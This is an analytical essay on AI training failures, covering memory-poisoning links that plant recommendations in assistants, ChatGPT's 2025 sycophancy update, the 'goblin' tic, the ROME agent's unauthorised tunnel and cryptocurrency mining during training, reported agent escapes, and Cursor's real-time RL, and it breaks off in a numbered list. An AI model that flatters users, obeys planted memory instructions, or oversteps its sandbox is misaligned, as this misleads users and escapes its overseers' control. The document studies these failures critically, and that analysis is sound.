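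All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted sites that gave health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins, whose makers marketed them as a way to get cited more often by AI. It also noted that many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

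Microsoft counted only attempts. It did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instructions, or whether any of them later changed a recommendation. It also did not give the total number of links it reviewed, so the 50 prompts do not show how common the practice is. In Microsoft's demonstration with a made-up website, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source after a click. This shows that planting could work, but not how often it did, and Microsoft acknowledged that the effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also invented.

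Gmail's defences do not transfer easily to this problem. A false report about spam is one among thousands of honest reports from other people, but an assistant's memory usually serves one person and may contain only one entry on a subject. A cap of one entry per company would still let a company plant that entry. Microsoft's protections include separating the user's instructions from outside content, but a link that fills in the request makes the company's words look like the user's own. An assistant could ask the user before it saves anything from such a link, and record where each memory came from.

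Microsoft's other protections for its Copilot assistant include filters for known attack patterns, continuous monitoring, and a page where users can see and delete what the assistant has saved. Deleting a bad entry is easy, but the user must first suspect that it is there. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. That is better evidence than a list of protections, but Microsoft did not say how many cases it retried or which protection was responsible. It advised users to check the assistant's saved memories and security teams to search their organisations' mail for suspicious links.

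*MemoryDojo* (2026) ran laboratory tests of attacks on several memory systems that already contained a long history of ordinary conversations. The attacks still worked, but less well than on memories without that history. Most of the difference arose after the planted entry had been saved, because it then had to compete with everything else the system might retrieve. Honest reports protect a spam filter similarly, by outnumbering the false ones. An assistant with little in its memory is therefore probably easier to influence than one that someone has used for months.

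Poisoned assistants remained about as good at their tasks in these tests, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. But in three of the systems, A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, poisoning made the assistant worse at recalling ordinary conversations. The effect was not significant in two others, Letta and Memora. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested the simpler defence of adding protective instructions to the assistant's prompt. Some instructions made the assistants less susceptible, but only in certain settings.

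## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and its goblins in 2026

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter its users, which it had learned to do partly from their ratings. These users were giving honest opinions, unlike the spammers who sent Gmail false reports, but people often like an answer that agrees with them. A year later OpenAI traced another habit, frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward intended for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The company published post-mortems of both episodes.

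### The update of April 2025

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two post-mortems on the flattery, explains how the company makes these updates. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model. The model first learns to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in the RL stage, several reward signals score its answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

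The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or describe the primary one.

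The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the thumbs data this way before, despite collecting it for years (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's earlier post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so what was new may have been turning them into a separate reward.

According to OpenAI, the updated model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise users whether or not they are right. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

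### How a second reward can reverse a preference

An invented example shows how a new reward can change a model's behaviour while the old reward stays in place. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer points out its flaws, and a flattering answer praises it. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, but users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

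0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.3 − 0.7w

The candid answer loses its lead when w, the weight on ratings, reaches 3/7, or about 43%. At 40% it is still ahead by 0.02, but at 50% the flattering answer is ahead by 0.05. Because RL keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on what users see.

The same arithmetic shows how two changes that each pass a test alone can fail together. Suppose ratings get 30% of the weight, and a separate change to the training halves the extra reward that the primary signal gives for candour.

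| Changes in the update | Weight of ratings | Primary signal's preference for candour | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ratings added | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Primary signal weakened | 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both | 30% | 0.15 | −0.015 |

Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but the company similarly suspected that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined with the others. A test of the combined model would reveal this only if it measured flattery.

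### Good results and uneasy testers

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The offline tests, in which the model answers a prepared set of questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that told sincere users what they wanted to hear could pass all of them.

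OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences, and how much they use the product. The update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely whether its answers had become better or only more pleasing.

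The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before its release. Some reported that this model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

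OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' doubts. That criticism is fair, although the decision is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI did not report in its post-mortem how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, a rule to stop whenever somebody felt uneasy would have blocked most of them. Asking testers specifically about flattery would have given their doubts more weight.

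### The emergency instruction and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched users' reactions, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the flattery without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune.

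OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had the earlier checkpoint and because ChatGPT's model learned only when the company trained a new version. The time between updates also gave people a chance to notice problems. They have much less time with Cursor's Composer, a coding model retrained every few hours on its users' reactions. Even so, the faulty ChatGPT model was public for several days. The A/B test had missed the problem, which became clear from users' complaints over a weekend.

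In the shorter post-mortem, OpenAI explained the difference by saying that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time but find it irritating by the tenth. Ratings of single answers would largely miss that later irritation because they record the first reaction.

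### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. Because it had not announced the flattering update in advance, it said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

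In its earlier post-mortem, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities, because it believed no single default could suit everyone. That plan later led OpenAI to train with another flawed reward.

### Whether the flattery declined

OpenAI's most direct countermeasure was to penalize flattery during training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent version of GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free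 users and 75% less common among paying users.

The real-traffic figures are the best published evidence that OpenAI reduced the problem, because they compare two models in ordinary use. They also show that GPT-5 improved on a later GPT-4o, not just on the version OpenAI had withdrawn. But OpenAI defined and measured sycophancy itself, and it had used a similar score as a reward when training GPT-5. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the decline came from the new reward.

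Some users then found GPT-5 too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier". OpenAI said that users would notice small touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. The person who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before. OpenAI was again changing the model's manner in response to users' reactions, but it now had a test for sycophancy.

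Outside researchers also found less flattery in GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes long conversations between chatbots and simulated users. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed more, but it still produced nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back. When the researchers tested GPT-5 through its API, the connection that developers' programs use, it behaved completely differently than it had in another team's tests less than two months earlier. A good test result may therefore not hold for long, even if the model's name stays the same.

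*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models give in to pressure from users. A simulated user sends five messages, reacting to each reply. In one scenario, the user is anxious about a performance review and wants help to justify manipulating test data. A second language model judges whether the assistant stuck to the facts and kept its praise in proportion. Five of the eight models failed roughly half or more of the 390 scenarios. GPT-6-Astra, released in September 2026, failed 27.4%, close to the best result.

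These rates do not describe everyday conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues built the scenarios to be difficult and preferred ones that another model had failed. A more widely useful finding is that in 94% of the failures the judge cited, the assistant gave way at some point after its first reply. OpenAI's offline sycophancy test for GPT-5 used a fixed set of messages, so no user could react to an unwelcome answer and press the point.

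The same study also tried telling the models to put accuracy first. This greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight, but they more often ignored or misrepresented the feelings that users had shared. A longer instruction that asked for accuracy and warmth together did better. The results for GPT-6-Astra were:

| Instruction | Scenarios failed through sycophancy | Scenarios failed through coldness or similar faults |
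|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the last instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might do less well elsewhere. Still, the table supports OpenAI's use of an emergency instruction in April 2025, and it shows why a company should not judge such a fix only by how much it reduces flattery.

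Ordinary users may also get more flattery than researchers do. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave chatbots personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault. Sometimes they presented the same conflict from both sides, and counted the model as sycophantic if it told both people they were not to blame. They also measured whether the model validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's version of events. With all four measures combined, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the consumer app and 63.6% through the API.

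The combined figure exaggerates the problem, since it is sometimes right to validate a person's feelings or criticise gently. Telling both sides that they are blameless is harder to excuse, and ChatGPT did this 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Klem and Peters could not determine which feature of the app was responsible. They cite a review which found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through APIs. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by contrast, GPT-4o praised users more through the API than in the app, and GPT-5 hardly differed between the two.

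Other companies' models are also sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, and this tendency had not changed significantly since 2024. GPT-5's improvement on OpenAI's own measure was therefore not part of a general decline in sycophancy.

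### Tests that can block a launch

OpenAI also tests for more serious effects of an overly agreeable chatbot. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, as a result, 65–80% fewer responses to people in distress fell short of the desired behaviour. The company also introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

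A release in August 2026 shows how hard it is to decide whether a bad test result should block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, includes results from long simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of the model's messages that broke company policy tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

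That decision can be defended because the simulated users were adversarial, OpenAI had chosen the cases for their difficulty, and the new model still did better than several earlier ones. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so an experiment with real users can easily miss an increase. OpenAI had also relied on reassuring results from real users in April 2025, despite another check that suggested a problem. The report contains no separate sycophancy test, although OpenAI had promised to make such tests part of its release process. OpenAI may have run one without publishing the result.

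OpenAI has since added tests that can hold a model back even earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within the limits people set for it, before most employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests mainly because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so they do not fulfil the promise about flattery, but they apply the same principle that a model's behaviour can be a reason to hold it back. In October 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending") that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

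### How much harm flattery does

OpenAI's post-mortems list mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but they do not measure any harm caused while the faulty model was in use. Experiments on other models have had mixed results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people who discussed a past conflict with an AI prompted to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI was prompted to be the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison does not show whether either group would have done better without AI.

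In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, about 1,500 participants worked on problems such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, while others decided alone. The chatbots gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

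This is probably because a flattering adviser can still supply useful facts and counterarguments. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this benefit almost disappeared, though people did not become more extreme than they would have been without the chatbot. The result is reassuring about everyday decisions but has little bearing on someone who spends weeks discussing a delusion or thoughts of self-harm with a chatbot.

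Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. That fits the events of April 2025, when a model that had pleased people in an A/B test soon annoyed many of them. Users' ratings may reward a little flattery, but RL can push a model well past the amount people want.

### The goblins

In November 2025 users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal habits in the model, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were still uncommon enough that nobody was alarmed.

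ChatGPT's mentions of goblins became more frequent with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could then select, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its instructions were to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world.

To see how large that difference is, imagine 100,000 responses containing 1,000 mentions:

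| Setting | Responses | Mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 667 | 267 |
| All others | 97,500 | 333 | 3.4 |

On average, a response in the Nerdy setting therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response outside it. The totals are invented, but the ratio follows from OpenAI's percentages. The ratio does not show that training caused the mentions, since an instruction to be playful could have produced them by itself, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

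OpenAI therefore examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from RL training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, although OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were. The reward may have been higher for playful answers in general, which often mentioned goblins, rather than for goblins themselves. Replacing the goblin in each answer with a plainer image and scoring it again would test this. Either way, goblins would become more common, because RL reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers contain.

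### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But it found that during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also increased in answers written without those instructions. They increased by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point.

ChatGPT's personalities are different instructions to the same network, so training that changes its answers under one personality can change its answers under others. A reward that applies under only one personality cannot discourage a habit under the rest, so OpenAI would have needed another signal to penalize irrelevant mentions of goblins in ordinary answers. It had no reason to create one before it knew about the problem.

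The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI reuses some rollouts from RL, the model's recorded attempts at a task, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those examples mention goblins, the next round of training trains the model to mention them more often, and it then produces more such examples. OpenAI found many of them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

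Reusing even a modest share of a model's answers as training data can make a habit much more common in that data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary training examples mentions a goblin, but 50 in 1,000 of the model's own answers do. If those answers make up a tenth of the next training set, 5.9 in every 1,000 examples will mention one, almost six times as many as before. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove the habit from the product but leave these examples in the data.

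### Why a harmless habit matters

The goblins did little harm, but the same process could spread a harmful habit. In a hypothetical case, a company offers a "supportive" personality and rewards it for reassuring people. If the reassurance spread as the goblins did, users who never chose that personality might hear that a worrying symptom is probably nothing. The company might then train its next model on those answers. The goblin case cannot show that a harmful habit would spread as easily, since other rewards might suppress it.

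A harmful habit would also be harder to trace. OpenAI could count goblins with a word search but still took several months to find the cause. No single word identifies unjustified reassurance, so removing examples that contain a certain word does little to prevent it, and more sophisticated filters may fail too. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Blank and colleagues and by Engels and Nanda, in which models became sycophantic even after careful filtering of their training data.

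### The repairs and GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which had produced most of the mentions of goblins and gremlins by the reasoning version of GPT-5.4, in mid-March 2026. Such mentions then became less frequent. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless the subject was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The public learned of this instruction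 when OpenAI posted Codex's instructions online. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared there twice.

The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model, and the post-mortem includes a command that lets users switch the instruction off and "let the creatures run free". OpenAI also built new tools for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training. A model trained from the start without the faulty reward and the creature examples would be a better test of the repairs, but OpenAI published its post-mortem in April 2026, too early to include such a test.

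## ROME, a coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

A coding agent runs commands on a computer as well as writing text, so it can do damage before anyone releases it. In March 2026, news reports drew attention to a passage in a technical report on ROME, a coding agent trained by teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to the passage, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. There is fairly good evidence that the agent's commands caused this, but much weaker evidence that it learned to do so through RL.

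### Practising on real servers

The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME as a language model with 30 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen3. The team first trained it on large amounts of code and on recordings of stronger models at work, including Claude and a bigger Qwen model, and finished with reinforcement learning.

In each rollout, ROME receives a task such as repairing a faulty program. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and ROME reads the output before choosing the next command. At the end, the task's tests run on the result, and ROME earns a reward only if every test passes. The training software then adjusts the model and uses the new version for more rollouts. The team picked about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from 60,000 candidates and uploaded the tests only after the agent had finished, which makes it harder to cheat on the grading.

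The simulated bicycle's falls were harmless, but ROME ran commands on Alibaba's cloud servers, where mistakes could do real damage. The team therefore gave each task its own sandbox, meant to contain any damage if an agent crashed or wrecked its files. ROCK, the software that manages the sandboxes, can also restrict which parts of the network each sandbox may contact.

### Alarms from the firewall

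Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations by the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform many calculations to earn digital coins. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or badly configured rules for outgoing traffic.

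However, the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. No task prompt included instructions to take these steps, and the tasks did not require them.

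The team singled out two findings. The agent had opened and used an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic. It had also diverted GPUs, the processors that train the model, to mining. This raised training costs and created a legal risk for the company, because China prohibits cryptocurrency mining.

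The first warning had not come from the training curves, which is unsurprising because the reward depended only on the tests. An attempt that repaired the program and mined coins would earn the same reward as one that only repaired the program. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had called this kind of harm a negative side effect, using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.

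### How much the records establish

The match between alerts and episodes is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1,000 sandboxes were active and each ran code a tenth of the time, about 100 agents would be running code at any given moment, so every alert would coincide with some of them, whatever its cause. The match would be much stronger evidence if the team traced each alert to one machine and the agent working on it. The paper does not explain how precisely the team could trace them.

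The model's logs are better evidence because they apparently contain the commands that caused the traffic, but the paper prints none of them. It also leaves out how many violations there were, how many rollouts they came from, how long the mining lasted, and what passed through the outside connection. The team writes that it analysed the logs statistically, but its account of the incident gives no figures from that analysis.

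The basic story is somewhat more credible because it is embarrassing to a team that was presenting a new model, but no outsider has confirmed it. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions in March 2026, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters either when the news agency investigated the behaviour of agents that use Chinese models. The resulting article, AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), draws on more than 200 documents and a dozen interviews. Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which such agents showed behaviour like deception or testing their boundaries. It found no evidence that any agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. ROME's outside connection does not contradict this, since the team never reports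 that the model copied itself anywhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese examples were not particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but that misbehaviour would become harder to deal with as agents improved.

A public monitor run by the OECD also lists the incident, under the title *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The entry does not independently confirm the incident, because an AI program wrote its summary from news coverage. Its explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident also mentions a wrongful-death lawsuit over a different company's chatbot, apparently because a news story about ROME had mentioned the lawsuit.

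### Did RL teach the agent to mine?

The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the behaviours with "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that a capable AI will seek things like money and computing power because they help with almost any task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* instead described the mining as a way to achieve a high score.

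The paper supports neither reading. ROME's score depended on tests of a program inside a sandbox, and mining cryptocurrency had no obvious use in passing them. Mining would more likely have slowed the work. Probing the network is easier to explain, since an agent missing a piece of software might find a copy elsewhere and use it to finish its task.

RL can still preserve a useless action. ROME's training rewarded whole stretches of a successful attempt, with more credit for steps near the end, and could not identify steps that contributed nothing. Suppose the agent runs a mining command in 1 of every 100 attempts, and half of all attempts succeed with or without it. On average, 1% of the successful attempts will contain the command, the same share as before, so training has no consistent effect on it. In a single batch, though, that share can change by chance. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed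 and the one with the mining command is among them, the command appears in 2% of the successes and becomes slightly more likely, but if that attempt fails, the command becomes slightly less likely.

A habit could spread this way by accident, but it would grow steadily only if the attempts that included mining succeeded more often than the rest. The team could have checked this by comparing the success rates, and could also have run the same tasks with the model from before RL. If that model mined just as often, RL did not create the behaviour. The paper reports neither comparison.

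ROME may not have been the model responsible. The account appears in a chapter on preparing data and begins with the production of recorded attempts, for which the team ran several language models. It ends with new safety data for "subsequent post-training", which suggests that RL was still to come. But it also mentions "RL traces", which points to a model in the middle of RL, possibly an earlier version of ROME. If one of the other models ran the commands, ROME's training did not cause them, and this would not be a case of an agent learning something harmful.

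### Imitation, bad packages and loose rules

ROME may have been imitating its training data. The team had trained it on code from about a million public software projects and had collected examples of command-line work, including system administration, from developer forums. Some of this material could easily have contained mining scripts or instructions for connecting to remote machines, and a model that has seen such commands will occasionally produce them in the wrong place. During reinforcement learning, ROME also copied early steps from successful attempts at difficult tasks, some possibly by other models. An unnecessary command in one of those attempts could have spread this way.

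The other serious possibility is contaminated software. Coding agents often install packages, which are bundles of code written by other people, and a malicious package can start mining as soon as it is installed. The logs would then show the agent running the command that led to the mining, even though it had only tried to install a tool. A commenter in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the outside connection would have been almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker who wanted to look around inside the system.

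A malicious package could explain all the reported behaviour, because intruders who break into cloud servers often probe the internal network, connect to a machine they control and mine coins. The team rules out prompts that asked for mining, but a malicious package could mine without one. The team was aware of the danger, since it later planted malicious files and vulnerable packages in its own safety exercises. It does not say in the paper whether it checked for either in the software that the agents had installed.

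The team initially suspected loose network rules, which explain how the traffic got out but not why it was sent. The rules may well have contributed to the problem whichever explanation is right.

The exact commands would probably show what caused the mining. If the agent downloaded a mining program by name and configured it, that would be strong evidence that a bad package wasn't the cause. The account meant to receive the coins would also help. An account linked to known attacks would suggest an intruder, and one copied from a public tutorial would suggest imitation. The paper identifies neither the program nor the account.

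### Safety training without a before and after

In response, the team sorted the problems it found into three groups. "Safety and security" covers harmful actions and giving in to malicious input. "Controllability" covers breaking rules or overstepping limits during a task, and "trustworthiness" covers behaviour that people cannot check, such as hiding an aim or tampering with logs. The paper does not report how many incidents fell into each group, or whether the agent had tampered with any logs.

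The team then collected, bought and generated examples of dangerous situations, and built a system that inserts them into ordinary tasks. In one example, the agent is editing code when text in the prompt, a project file or a tool description encourages it to change protected system files as a shortcut. For each situation, the team produced a "golden" trajectory for later training, which is a recorded attempt that completes the task without the unsafe step.

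In most of these exercises, something in the agent's surroundings prompts the unsafe action. The exercises are good preparation if a malicious package caused the mining. But the team believes the behaviour arose without any such prompt, and an agent that has learned to distrust suspicious files might still run a mining command of its own accord.

The team reports no measurements of how well the classification, the scenarios or the golden trajectories worked. Its evaluation plan covers tool use, general problem-solving and command-line work, but lists no safety tests. ROME solved 57.4% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but that score does not measure whether it also mined cryptocurrency.

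Counting firewall violations per thousand rollouts before and after the new training would have been a simple way to measure its effect. If the behaviour was rare, this would have required many rollouts. For example, if 1 rollout in 10,000 had caused an alert, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the next 10,000 even if nothing had changed. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 rollouts. Since the alerts had been irregular from the start, a few weeks without any would have been weak evidence that the training had worked.

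### Network limits and independent alarms

Axios and Live Science report that the researchers also tightened ROME's restrictions, but the paper's account of the incident does not mention this. Elsewhere, the paper lists network limits for each sandbox among ROCK's ordinary features, without saying when the team introduced them. The limits may have been in place during the incident and failed, or the team may have added or tightened them afterwards. The paper gives no figure for how much unauthorised traffic they stopped.

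Network restrictions are still the most promising safeguard in the paper. A strict version blocks all outside addresses except those on a short list. This stops an unauthorised connection whether it comes from ROME, another model or a malicious package, so engineers can use it before they know the cause. Safety training, by contrast, requires them to anticipate what the agent might do.

Limiting network access is difficult mainly because programming tasks often require downloads, and an approved download site can carry a malicious package. Developers can avoid this by putting everything a task needs into the sandbox beforehand and cutting off the network completely. The ROME team had already taken a step towards this by removing RL tasks that relied on unreliable outside services, though it did so because a failed connection could make a good attempt look like a bad one. Network limits also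 don't stop a program from wasting computing power inside the sandbox, so each task needs a separate limit on how much it can use.

The firewall monitored traffic from outside the sandboxes, so its alerts did not depend on the agent's own records, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's check for invented test runs did. But it could not detect harm that stayed within a sandbox, such as deleted files, and it raised alerts only after violations had begun. The alerts also did not identify the agent responsible. If each alert had identified the sandbox, the system could have paused that rollout automatically, and the team would not have had to match timestamps afterwards.

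### Incidents at other companies

Several American developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents escaped a laboratory and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to AsiaOne. By August, Meta had become the third large developer to admit to an incident of this general kind, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit…*. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An investigation does not show that an agent did anything wrong, or that it learned to do so in training.

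Chinese companies have disclosed less. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that outsiders don't know whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because companies might not report it. The ROME team's disclosure is therefore unusual, although it is only a few paragraphs long and leaves out a lot.

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident with a four-part plan to prevent a recurrence, covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The ROME team's paper covers the first three in some form but has no incident response plan. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said it was separately reviewing how it handles such incidents during training and evaluation. The ROME team's response was similarly delayed because its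 first investigation looked for an ordinary security fault while the violations continued.

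## Cursor's Composer, retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

ROME's problems arose on its developers' own servers, before release. Composer, the coding agent in the code editor Cursor, also learns through RL, but part of its training takes place while programmers use it for their work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) explained how Cursor used those programmers' reactions to train a new version of the model as often as every five hours. It also reported two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reported the editor's new name in December.

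### The five-hour cycle

Composer does most of its learning in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer is much harder to imitate. Cursor therefore adds what it calls real-time RL, a form of online learning in which the feedback comes from real sessions. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, and people use it.
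2. Software in the editor records how they respond.
3. Cursor's servers turn these sessions, which amount to billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), into reward signals.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights accordingly.
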